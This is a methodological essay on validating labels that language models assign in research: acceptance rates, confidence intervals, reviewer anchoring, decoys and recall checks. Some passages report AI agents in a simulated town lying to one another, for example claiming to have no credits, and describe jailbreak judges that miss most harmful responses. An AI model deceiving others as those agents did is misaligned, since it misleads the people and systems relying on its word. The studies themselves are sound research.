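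The validation supports the claim that the method usually describes a conversation reasonably well. It provides little evidence about any particular value, because three quarters of the labels for Claude's values appear in fewer than 0.04% of conversations. Even a random sample of 80 conversations would have at most a 3% chance of including any given one of these labels. Conversations that users submit as feedback may also be unusual, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether two reviewers would reach the same verdict. The frequencies they report, such as 17.4% of conversations for "transparency", therefore measure how often the model assigned a label, which may differ from how often Claude expresses the value.

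### Confirming every label for the gravest codes

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and the codebook has 28 codes, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. A Gemini model scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted a code. The researchers set the cutoff for applying a label at 7 for most codes. They raised it to 9 for the codes about harm and a few others to maximize precision, and they note that a higher cutoff should lower recall.

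Because the subject is sensitive, two researchers read every message labelled as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal-thought labels (85.2%) and 82 of 133 violent-thought labels (61.7%), and used only the confirmed messages in their analyses.

If those verdicts are right, the logs contain at least 69 messages with suicidal thoughts and at least 82 with violent ones. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers did not check every message below the cutoff in the same way, and raising the cutoff to 9 put more messages below it. Moore and colleagues also warn that their tool may not recognise the many euphemisms people use for suicide. The counts therefore can't show that such messages were rare.

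The missed messages also matter for conclusions about how the chatbots responded. After 56.4% of the confirmed suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help. If the annotating model mostly finds explicit statements, and chatbots respond this way most often to explicit statements, the share for all suicidal messages would be lower than 56.4%.

Moore and colleagues did a separate check that included some messages the model had not labelled. For each code, annotators judged ten messages that the model had labelled and ten chosen at random, without seeing the model's answers. Across all 560 messages, the model's recall was 95.8%. Verification bias makes that figure too high for the logs as a whole, because half of the messages were in the sample only because the model had labelled them. Among the 280 random messages, the annotators found 25 that fitted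 the code being judged. The model had missed six of these, so its recall was 76%.

Even the 76% figure combines all 28 codes. The paper's appendix reports 100% recall for suicidal thoughts because the annotators confirmed eight messages and found none that the model had missed. But the logs contain only 69 confirmed cases, so a random sample of ten messages had almost no chance of including a missed one. A useful random sample for a code this rare would have to be far larger.

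### How to put an interval on an acceptance rate

When reviewers check only a sample of the proposed labels, the acceptance rate is an estimate and needs a confidence interval. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share accepted and n is the number reviewed. It works badly for the high rates and small samples that are typical of these checks. It gives a range of 96.3% to 101.2% for 79 acceptances out of 80, and 100% with no uncertainty for 10 out of 10.

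*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tests confidence-interval formulas on small evaluations of language models. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the textbook formula for large samples, but in small samples the formula's intervals contained the true value less often than they should. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval based on the beta distribution. The developers of a statistics package also compared several methods and chose the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data, as they report in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

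With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval contains every value of the true precision that would put the observed share of accepted labels within 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is calculated from each candidate value instead of the observed share, so it does not drop to zero when reviewers accept every label. If reviewers accept 79 of 80 labels, the interval runs from 93.3% to 99.8%.

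Huang and colleagues report this result as 98.8% ± 3.3%, which implies an impossible upper limit of 102.1%. The 3.3 matches the half-width of the Wilson interval, but that interval is centred on 96.5%.

Acceptance rates from small samples are less precise. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of errors in clinical notes written by AI, a reviewer upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings. In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, an annotator upheld 97 of 102 labels. Both rates are close to the 95% in Rosenbusch's film test, but the confidence interval for *One note in three* is more than twice as wide as those for the other two studies.

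| Check | Accepted | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbusch, film script | 95 of 100 | 95.0% | 89% to 98% |
| *DOCKET*, eleven labelling steps together | 97 of 102 | 95.1% | 89% to 98% |
| *One note in three*, errors in clinical notes | 20 of 21 | 95.2% | 77% to 99% |
| Huang and colleagues, Claude's values | 79 of 80 | 98.8% | 93% to 99.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, users' values | 75 of 80 | 93.8% | 86% to 97% |
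| Huang and colleagues, response type | 72 of 80 | 90.0% | 81% to 95% |
| Moore and colleagues, chatbot claims sentience | 13 of 14 | 92.9% | 69% to 99% |
| Moore and colleagues, chatbot facilitates violence | 3 of 10 | 30.0% | 11% to 60% |

These intervals account only for sampling error. They assume that the reviewers are right, that the labels are independent of one another, and that the reviewed labels are a random sample of the proposed ones, which is not true of Huang and colleagues' feedback conversations. Moore and colleagues read all 133 violent-thought labels, so 61.7% is the exact share they confirmed in those logs and needs no interval. Their earlier sample of ten had given 80%, with an interval from 49% to 94%.

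### How a pooled rate hides a weak code

Annotators upheld 183 of the 299 labels in Moore and colleagues' sample, a pooled precision of 61.2%. Few codes had a precision close to that. The annotators upheld 13 of 14 labels for a chatbot claiming to be sentient but only 3 of 10 for a chatbot facilitating violence. The intervals for these two codes in the table do not overlap, even though the samples are small.

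The weak codes affect some of the paper's prominent findings. According to its introduction, chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them, although one sentence in the results gives 17%. Researchers had confirmed all 82 disclosures, but not the model's labels for which replies facilitated violence. The true share could therefore be well below a third. But it could be closer to a third than the 3-in-10 acceptance rate suggests, since a label for facilitating violence is more likely to be right when the user has just threatened someone.

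Another code covers messages in which the chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The paper reports it in 37.5% of chatbot messages. Annotators upheld 4 of 13 such labels. They also disagreed with each other, and all three never applied the code to the same message in its sample of 20. The code may be too vague for humans or models to apply consistently.

Moore and colleagues could find these weak codes because they sampled every code separately. The model assigned roughly 875,000 labels across the 28 codes, and about 3,000 of them were for the eight codes about self-harm and violence. A random sample of 100 labels from the whole set would have about a 70% chance of containing no labels from those eight codes, and its acceptance rate would almost entirely reflect the common codes.

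Sampling each code separately makes each sample small, so the rate for any one code is imprecise. The annotator for *DOCKET* checked ten labels from each of eleven steps in the labelling process, and the pooled acceptance rate was 95%. Even if all ten labels from one step were right, the interval for that step would run from 72% to 100%. Nine other steps had not yet been checked, so the 95% does not apply to them.

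Acceptance rates can also vary with features other than the code, such as the type of evidence behind a label. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a language model to judge whether generated medical text revealed a sensitive diagnosis. A human annotator working independently upheld 32 of 51 positive labels (63%). The annotator upheld only 3 of the 18 labels based solely on symptoms (17%), but 29 of the other 33 (88%). An annotator then reviewed all 1,270 positive labels in the study that were based solely on symptoms, which was a better use of time than rechecking labels that were usually right.

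### When precision is enough

An acceptance check is enough to support a claim that something exists. Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 violent-thought labels, and the 51 they rejected do not weaken that finding. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" that pointed to possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). They passed these to Anthropic's safety teams, who could investigate each case without knowing how many others the method had missed.

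In *One note in three*, the researchers chose not to look for two kinds of error in the clinical notes, and the paper reports that these errors are "not measured and are not zero". The same description applies to labels that a model failed to propose, which an acceptance rate does not count.

Acceptance is also enough when a study needs a clean set of examples and people have checked every label in it. The model's precision then doesn't matter, because reviewers remove its mistakes before the analysis. Reviewers for *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) checked every tag a model proposed for 257 research papers. They also searched each paper for concerns the model had missed, so the results could also be used for counting.

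The design is strongest when reviewers can test each label against hard evidence. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns in which ten AI agents lived, traded and voted for up to 15 days. Each town's agents ran on a single model (Claude, Grok, Gemini or GPT-5-mini), except in one town that used a mixture. A language model read 70,489 logged actions and flagged 81 as deception. The researchers compared every flag with the simulation's records. For example, when an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none, they could check the claim against the ledger.

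The share of flags that reviewers confirmed varied greatly between towns. They confirmed all 29 in the Claude town, if one includes 11 from experiments in which agents openly planned to spread false claims, but only 12 of 28 in the mixed town, 5 of 16 in the Gemini town and 4 of 8 in the Grok town. A pooled rate of 62% would hide this variation, and the raw flag counts would make the Claude and mixed towns look almost equally deceptive. Akkil and colleagues report only the confirmed cases and call their counts lower bounds.

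The audit establishes that agents in four of the five towns deceived each other. It gives weaker support to the finding that the Claude town had the most deception. That town had 18 confirmed cases after the researchers excluded the experiments. The mixed town had nine more flags that the records could neither confirm nor refute, and if all nine were deceptions, its total would be 21, more than the Claude town's. The counts also depend on how often an agent repeated a lie. A claim sent to five other agents produced five flags, and the 29 flags in the Claude town came from only about six episodes. Checking the flags also can't reveal lies the model missed, so a town where it missed more lies would look more honest than it was.

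## Experiments on how seeing a label changes the reviewer's verdict

An acceptance rate equals precision only if reviewers accept every correct label and reject every wrong one. Anchoring makes that doubtful, since a reviewer may confirm a plausible label they would not have chosen if they hadn't seen it first.

### Crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's suggested labels changes annotators' choices, using 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Their main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. The codebook had 20 codes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and five people annotated each quotation. A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw codes suggested by GPT-4.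 One group saw them as a line of text, another as a line that named AI as the source, and the third already highlighted on the form. Everyone could choose any code or none.

Schroeder and colleagues counted a code as the crowd's answer if at least three of the five annotators chose it. The control group chose 40% of the codes GPT-4 had suggested, and the groups that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them. A project that only asked people to review the suggestions would have reported something like the higher range as the model's precision. Even if the aided groups accepted every suggestion the control group would have chosen, they must have accepted roughly 68% to 78% of the suggestions it would not have chosen.

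Using the aided labels as the answer key also made the models look better. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same test with its own suggestions. Seeing suggestions also changed the substantive findings. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination in the control group's labels, with 4 quotations, but tied for second most common, with 19, in the labels of people who saw the text suggestions.

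Reviewing suggestions saved no time. The control group spent 54 seconds on each quotation. The aided groups spent 66 to 79 seconds, though they also had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. They reported more confidence in their answers than the control group did.

The participants were crowdworkers applying subjective codes, and their agreement with one another was low to moderate. The control group's majority is therefore an unreliable answer key, and some of the extra codes in the aided groups may be correct codes that the control group missed. The experiment shows that suggestions change the labels substantially, but not how much of that change is error. Schroeder and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a more open-ended task, in which analysts drew up different lists of topics depending on whether they had seen a model's list.

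### Reviewers who saw planted errors

To measure how often reviewers accept wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

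Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for valid values, although every screen displayed those rules. They therefore accepted 18% of the easiest errors and 69% of the hardest. Participants also made the opposite mistake with one correct figure. Recognising that it was correct required knowing the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% judged it correctly.

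A bonus for the most accurate participants had no meaningful effect, and neither did showing three wrong suggestions at the start. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors. Participants rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, when they had to type in the correct value for each one they rejected. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people review and correct the labels, so that accepting a label doesn't take less effort than rejecting it.

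The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of task difficulty. Judging how far to trust an acceptance rate doesn't require separating them, because an accepted wrong label inflates the rate whatever the reason.

Expertise helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but it may not help enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The experiment used images rather than text, and a real product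 might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

### Trials that found little anchoring

Two trials with text point the other way. Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Registrar*, had two pathologists extract details from 893 surgical pathology reports, starting from a language model's draft. The pathologists also labelled 196 of the reports without a draft. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, differed by an average of 0.015 between the two conditions, with a median difference of zero. Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

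A report may directly state many of the details in that trial, such as a tumour's grade, so a pathologist can check the draft against a sentence in the report. A wrong code for someone's motives can more easily look right. Shifts in opposite directions for different details could also produce an average near zero.

The second trial used a subjective task, so it is a closer match for the crowdworker experiment. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, asked two annotators to check a model's labels for 24 emotions and impressions on 40 Polish texts. The annotators agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so Langner and colleagues went back to showing the labels. They do not report how much agreement fell, and two annotators and 40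 texts are too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

Together, the experiments suggest that anchoring is weakest when the text makes the correct label clear and the reviewer knows the subject. Readers can't assume that a published acceptance rate comes from such a setting. A project can check for anchoring with little effort by having a few reviewers label some of the same passages without seeing suggestions.

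### The case for confirmation over an answer key

Some researchers would defend confirmation as the fairer test. If a passage fits two codes and the key records only one, a model that proposes the other gets a false positive and a missed label. A reviewer who sees the model's choice can accept it.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with one another on 93% of texts that different language models labelled alike, but on only 60% of texts where the models disagreed strongly. Many disputed labels therefore belong to texts on which experts would disagree too. Answer keys also contain plain mistakes. In *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications*, trained students labelled 186 publications and checked the labels in several rounds. Many errors remained, and senior researchers had to correct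 the labels before using them to test a model.

On this view, part of the jump from 40% to more than 80% in the crowdworker experiment came from people recognising good codes they would have overlooked. That may be true, but ordinary confirmation gives only the model this advantage. Reviewers might accept just as many human codes if those were also shown as suggestions. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) goes some way towards equal treatment by having three qualitative researchers code 15 sentences, then rate codes from one another, several models and the gold standard on the same scale from 1 to 5.

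The blind comparison by Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, treated both sets of codes equally and hid their source. The expert, who had taken no part in the coding, saw the two sets in random order and could choose one, call both adequate or call neither adequate. Of the 855 pairs, 555 compared a human with a model, 210 compared two models and 85 compared two humans.

The expert preferred human and model sets about equally often, and the small difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.537). The models still did badly by the usual measure, since the average overlap between a human's codes and a model's was 0.30, compared with 0.52 between two humans.

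The models differed widely, although the overall split was even. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its decided comparisons with humans, and GPT-4o won 39.8%. Liu and colleagues ranked all eight coders with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each coder a score β and sets the chance that coder i beats coder j at 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)). Claude Opus scored 0.351, the best human scored 0.288, and GPT-4o scored −0.524. These scores imply that Claude Opus would beat the best human 52% of the time and GPT-4o 71% of the time.

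The results for single codes show how an answer key made by humans can mislead. For "ELA Skills Development", a code for teaching English language arts, the expert favoured including the code 61% of the time when only the model had applied it and 30% of the time when only the human had. The human coders agreed fairly well with one another on this code, and Liu and colleagues infer that they shared a tendency to use it too sparingly. Scoring against their consensus would have counted many of the model's good labels as errors. The pattern reversed for "Tiered Scaffolding", where the expert favoured 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models' uses. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases, so the percentages are rough.

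Blind comparison also gives the expert some chance of noticing an omission, because the other set may contain the missing code. The comparison doesn't help when both sets omit the code. The method can show which of two coders an expert prefers, but not the recall of either.

### Correcting an acceptance rate for reviewer error

If a project knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct the acceptance rate. Let P be the true precision of the proposed labels, s the share of correct labels that reviewers accept, and f the share of wrong labels that they accept. Correct labels are a share P of the proposals and wrong ones a share 1 − P, so the acceptance rate is

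A = sP + f(1 − P).

Subtracting f from both sides gives A − f = P(s − f), and therefore

P = (A − f) / (s − f).

In the running example, the acceptance rate A is 0.90. If reviewers accept 98% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones, precision is 0.30 / 0.38, or 0.79. About 316 of the 400 proposed labels are then correct, although reviewers accepted 360. Those 360 would include about 310 correct labels and about 50 of the 84 wrong ones, so 86% of the labels that go forward to the analysis would be correct.

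*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula, from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, to language models that grade other models' answers. It also shows that the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true precision is below f / (1 − s + f). With the values above, that threshold is 97%, so the acceptance rate overstates the precision of all but a nearly perfect model.

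The correction adds uncertainty because s and f are themselves estimates. Suppose reviewers judge n proposed labels, and the project estimates f from m₀ labels known to be wrong and s from m₁ labels known to be correct. The variance of the corrected precision is approximately

[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − P)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + P² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

Before correction, 360 acceptances out of 400 give a 95% interval from 87% to 93%. If m₀ and m₁ are both 50, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adjusts for small samples, runs from 66% to 98%. They advise starting with about ten known labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind would shorten the interval most.

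The formula divides by s − f, so the corrected precision becomes unstable when reviewers accept wrong labels almost as often as correct ones. If s is 0.98 and f is 0.80, a rise of one percentage point in the acceptance rate raises the corrected precision by 5.6 points. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a language model's judgements of whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, only three known wrong items were available to estimate f, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

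If reviewers accept all 48 correct labels in a small test, s may still be below 1. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allows for this by treating the error rates as uncertain even when it observed no errors. With 48 test cases per group, the interval for its corrected difference between two groups included zero.

Borrowing s and f from another project is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. For one judge and a set of biology questions, s − f was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Reusing the rates could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler studied machine judges, but the same algebra applies to human reviewers, who may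 easily spot one model's mistakes and miss another's.

### Decoy labels

A project can estimate f, the rate at which reviewers accept wrong labels, by planting decoys it knows to be wrong among the labels they review. If reviewers accept 12 of 50 decoys, the estimate of f is 0.24. The decoys need the same format as the model's proposals so that reviewers can't tell them apart. Planting labels known to be correct gives an estimate of s, the rate at which reviewers accept correct labels.

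The simplest decoy is a code drawn at random from the codebook and attached to a passage. Most random codes have nothing to do with the passage, so reviewers can easily reject them. In *ABCD-LINK*, reviewers accepted only 6.0% of random decoys. A model's real mistakes are much harder to spot because they usually have some basis in the passage, which may be on the right topic but fail one of the codebook's conditions. Random decoys therefore make f too low and the corrected precision too high. In the running example, an f of 0.06 would put precision at 91%, slightly above the acceptance rate.

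The errors that Beck and colleagues planted show how much the choice of decoy matters. The table applies their false-acceptance rates to the running example, with A = 0.90 and s = 0.98.

| Type of planted error | Share accepted (f) | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt number | 18% | 90% |
| Wrong year or category | 23% | 89% |
| Breaks a rule in the instructions | 69% | 72% |

Decoys should therefore resemble the model's own mistakes, in roughly the same proportions. One way to make them is to choose a passage that narrowly fails a code's criteria and attach that code. Another is to use labels that a second model proposed and several people independently judged wrong. Both methods require care, because a near miss may turn out to be a reasonable label. If reviewers accept such a decoy, f comes out too high and the corrected precision too low.

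The most realistic decoys are the model's actual errors. To find them, experts would have to judge a random sample of the proposed labels without being influenced by the model's answers, for example by coding the passages first. But those judgments would already give a direct estimate of precision, so decoys are most useful to a project that lacks the resources for such a check or wants to monitor its reviewers over a long job.

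Decoys might make reviewers more suspicious than usual. Three wrong suggestions at the start did not change later verdicts, which is mildly reassuring, but those participants judged only ten tables.

### Letting reviewers add missing labels

Letting reviewers add missing labels that they notice finds real omissions, but it does not produce a complete answer key. Reviewers who see only passages with a proposed label never read the other 9,600. In the passages they do read, a list of suggestions can direct their attention to the codes on it and make the job feel finished once they have checked those codes.

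Suppose the model found a share r of the correct labels in the passages that reviewers read, and the reviewers add a share u of the ones it missed. If they make no other mistakes, the finished list contains r + u(1 − r) of the correct labels. Measured against that list, the model's recall appears to be

r / (r + u(1 − r)).

Apparent recall rises when reviewers find fewer of the labels the model missed. If true recall is 60% and reviewers find 70% of the missed labels, apparent recall is 68%. If the suggestions distract them so that they find only 20%, it rises to 88%.

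The crowdworker experiment is consistent with this. Although its annotators could add any code, GPT-4's F1 was still far higher against their labels than against the control group's. Schroeder and colleagues did not report additions separately, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from wrongly accepted suggestions, how much from correctly accepted ones and how much from omissions that nobody repaired.

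*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which people accept false suggestions, from omission errors, in which they overlook what the AI missed. It also points out that if the reference labels miss the same items as the model, a sceptical reviewer who adds one appears to have made a mistake. Scoring reviewers against such labels would therefore reward those who added nothing.

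It is safer for people to label a passage before they see the model's answer. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts in several languages by attributes of the speaker, worked in this order. An expert later re-examined cases where the annotators and the model disagreed, and found several labels that the annotators had overlooked. One was "vegetarian", which the model had correctly assigned to an Italian remark that something did not look vegetarian. Labelling first also left a record of what the annotators found without help. Combining their labels with the model's gives a more complete list than either alone, but it still lacks any label that both missed.

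## Measuring recall on a fully labelled part or on planted cases

Researchers can measure recall by recording every correct label in a small part of the corpus. With less work, they can also insert cases whose correct labels they already know and count how many of those labels the model finds.

### One task checked in two ways

*ABCD-LINK*, mentioned earlier for its random decoys, includes both an acceptance check and an exhaustive check of the same documents. The task is to find links between sentences in two related texts. In one dataset, a link joins a peer-review sentence to a paper sentence that it comments on, criticises or supports. In the other, a link joins sentences that report the same or closely related facts in two news articles. Each dataset contains 20 pairs of texts. A sentence can have several links or none. In a similar dataset, where the average review has 22 sentences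 and the average paper has 145, there are about 3,200 possible links per pair of texts.

Two systems proposed links. One was a retriever, which ranks the sentences in the second text by their similarity to a given sentence in the first. The other was a pipeline that passed the retriever's top 10 sentences for news, or top 20 for papers, to a language model, which decided which were links. The pipeline therefore misses any link that the retriever ranks below these cutoffs. On artificial reviews with known links, about a quarter of the links fell outside the top 20.

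For each sentence in a review, two crowdworkers saw up to eight candidates: the pipeline's top three, the retriever's top three and two random sentences from the paper. For news, they saw up to five: two from each system and one random sentence. Candidates appeared in document order, with no indication of which system had proposed them. The two crowdworkers had scored highest of 15 on a qualifying test. On the main task, their agreement was about 0.6 (Cohen's kappa).

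| Who proposed the link | Accepted, reviews | Accepted, news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever and pipeline | 77.7% | 68.6% | 73.1% |
| Pipeline only | 56.4% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| Retriever only | 42.7% | 17.8% | 30.3% |
| Random pair | 4.3% | 7.7% | 6.0% |

A researcher with only these figures would conclude that the language model improves on the retriever and that links proposed by both systems are the most likely to be correct, but both conclusions are about precision rather than recall.

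The random pairs are weak evidence of how many links the candidate lists left out. Annotators accepted 4.3% of random pairs in the review dataset, but most of those acceptances were probably mistakes, because the exhaustive check gave random pairs a precision of zero for reviews. If they had all been real links, a review sentence would have about six links in a paper of 145 sentences, and the short candidate lists would often omit some of them.

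For the exhaustive check, one researcher picked random sentences and searched all of the other text for everything that should link to them. This produced 102 links for reviews and 80 for news.

| System | Recall, news | Precision, news | Recall, reviews | Precision, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Retriever | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

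The pipeline missed 23% of the links in news and 41% in reviews, but the acceptance rates did not reveal this difference. Reviewers accepted almost the same share of the pipeline-only links in both datasets, and they accepted a larger share of the shared links in reviews than in news. The paper's conclusion that adding the language model doubles the retriever's recall and precision holds for reviews in the exhaustive check, but for news both figures rose by only about a third.

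### Why the two tables do not line up

The tables differ in several ways, so subtracting one from the other would be of little use for measuring, for example, how far reviewers overstated precision.

The first table separates links that only the pipeline proposed from links that both systems proposed. The pipeline's row in the second table covers all its links, including those the retriever also ranked highly. The pipeline's overall acceptance rate must therefore lie between the rates in the first two rows of the first table.

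The first table also covers only the top two or three links from each system, while the second has no such limit. If a sentence in a review has six links, a system limited to three can find at most half of them. When the researchers repeated the exhaustive check under the acceptance check's limits, the pipeline's recall on reviews fell from 0.59 to 0.43. On news it stayed at 0.77, presumably because few sentences in those short articles have more than two links.

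The figures in the second table also seem to be averages over sentences. The paper reports an F1 of 0.55 for the pipeline on reviews, but the harmonic mean of 0.59 and 0.62 is 0.60. This difference can arise if the researchers calculated each measure for every sentence and then averaged. This gives a sentence with one link as much weight as a sentence with nine. If a system finds the only link in one sentence and three of the nine in another, its average recall is 67%, although it found only 4 of the 10 links.

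The judgments also came from different people. Measured against the researcher's labels, which served as the answer key, the pipeline's precision on news was 0.93, far above the 57% to 69% of links that the reviewers accepted. The reviewers may have been too strict, or the researcher too generous. The paper also describes the acceptance figures as agreement between the two reviewers, so a link may have counted only if both accepted it.

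The links that both systems proposed had the highest acceptance rate but did poorly in the repeated check. On reviews, their recall was 0.24 and their precision 0.52, compared with 0.43 and 0.64 for the pipeline. The paper nevertheless calls this group a "conservative high-precision filter". The recall of 0.24 is also puzzling, because the same check gives the retriever a recall of only 0.18. The group is a subset of the retriever's links and can't have higher recall than the full list, so the rows must use different groupings or average over different sets of sentences.

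Regardless of these figures, keeping only the links that two systems agree on can raise precision but cannot raise recall above that of either system. A project that kept only the group of links with the highest acceptance rate would miss at least as many links as one that kept everything the pipeline proposed.

### How much a small exhaustive check can show

The researchers stopped labelling when the number of links reached about a tenth of the main study's totals, which they give as 1,022 and 804. Elsewhere the paper reports only 334 and 296 links in the same texts, so the larger totals probably include candidates that reviewers rejected. Depending on which count is right, each recall figure is based on about as many links as two to six pairs of texts would contain.

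If the 102 links were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for a recall of 0.59 would run from 0.49 to 0.68. For a recall of 0.77 on 80 links, it would run from 0.67 to 0.85. The real uncertainty is larger because links from the same review tend to be similarly easy or hard to find. One review full of vague remarks could lower recall for the whole sample.

The answer key also came from a single reader. The two reviewers often disagreed about whether a candidate was a link at all, so a second exhaustive reading would probably have produced a somewhat different list. Any links the first reader overlooked are missing from the denominator, so the measured recall is too high if the pipeline tends to overlook the same links.

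Such checks stay small because they take so long. Labelling the 102 links in reviews took 11 hours and the 80 in news took 5, mostly spent understanding the texts and making sure that nothing was missing. A reviewer in the acceptance check needed about 15 minutes per pair, or five hours for all 20 pairs in a dataset. Exhaustively labelling part of the review dataset therefore took more than twice as long as one reviewer needed to check the candidates for all of it.

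Even so, those 16 hours of work showed that the pipeline missed about two in five links in reviews. The result is precise enough to rule out a recall of 90% but not to distinguish 55% from 65%. That may be enough for a project that wants to know whether its counts are roughly complete.

### High precision with low recall

Data with a complete answer key show that precise annotators can have very low recall, so researchers cannot treat a good acceptance rate as a sign that few labels are missing.

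Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four models that decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. Jailbreak studies rely on such "judges" to count successful attacks. The test used 596 responses, each labelled by majority vote of three people. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose language models given a short instruction.

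The table gives Gao's precision and recall, along with the counts they imply. About 270 of the responses were harmful.

| Judge | Called harmful | Correctly | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 47 | 0.940 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16 | 0.889 | 0.059 |
| Trained classifier | 315 | 263 | 0.835 | 0.974 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 175 | 0.810 | 0.648 |

The two judges with the highest precision had by far the lowest recall. Perfect reviewers who checked only the responses that Qwen2.5-7B called harmful would accept 94% of its labels. They would never see the 223 harmful responses it missed. A safety study using this judge would report that 8% of the responses were harmful, when the true share was 45%.

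Comparing the judges by the number of accepted labels would have exposed the problem. The classifier had 263 correct labels and Qwen2.5-7B had 47, so the classifier's recall was 5.6 times as high. Of the classifier's 265 extra labels, 216 (82%) were correct. This is well over half, so by the rule derived earlier the classifier must have the higher F1. Reviewing only the proposed labels would have established both results, because all the judges worked on the same responses. A project with only one judge could not make this comparison.

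The exact figures may not hold in other settings, because Gao used one dataset, did not tune the instructions, and left larger commercial models for later work. A better prompt might have raised the general-purpose models' recall considerably. The main point still holds, because a project that used the same models and prompts would have seen the same reassuring acceptance rates.

*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) compared human coding with two setups of GPT-4o on 20 interviews with healthcare workers who had taken part in a stressful virtual-reality simulation. Researchers selected 428 excerpts relevant to the study's questions. GPT-4o without extra material found 238 of them (56%), and GPT-4o with access to a guide to thematic analysis found 124 (29%). Neither setup found the other 190 (44%).

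The first setup alone missed 190 excerpts, so the second found none of the human-selected excerpts that the first had missed. The second seemed more cautious, since only 14% of its excerpts were unique to it, compared with 21% for the first, although 27% of its excerpts were summaries instead of direct quotations. Someone who took a small share of unmatched excerpts as a sign of quality might have preferred the second setup, even though it found only about half as many of the human-selected excerpts as the first.

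The 44% is an imperfect measure of missed labels. The researchers and the models developed their codes separately, and the human codebook was much finer, with 65 subcodes to the models' 22. Some of the 190 excerpts may therefore illustrate distinctions that the models' codebook did not contain. The researchers may also have omitted relevant passages that the models found. Still, someone who read only the models' excerpts would have missed nearly half of what trained researchers thought worth recording.

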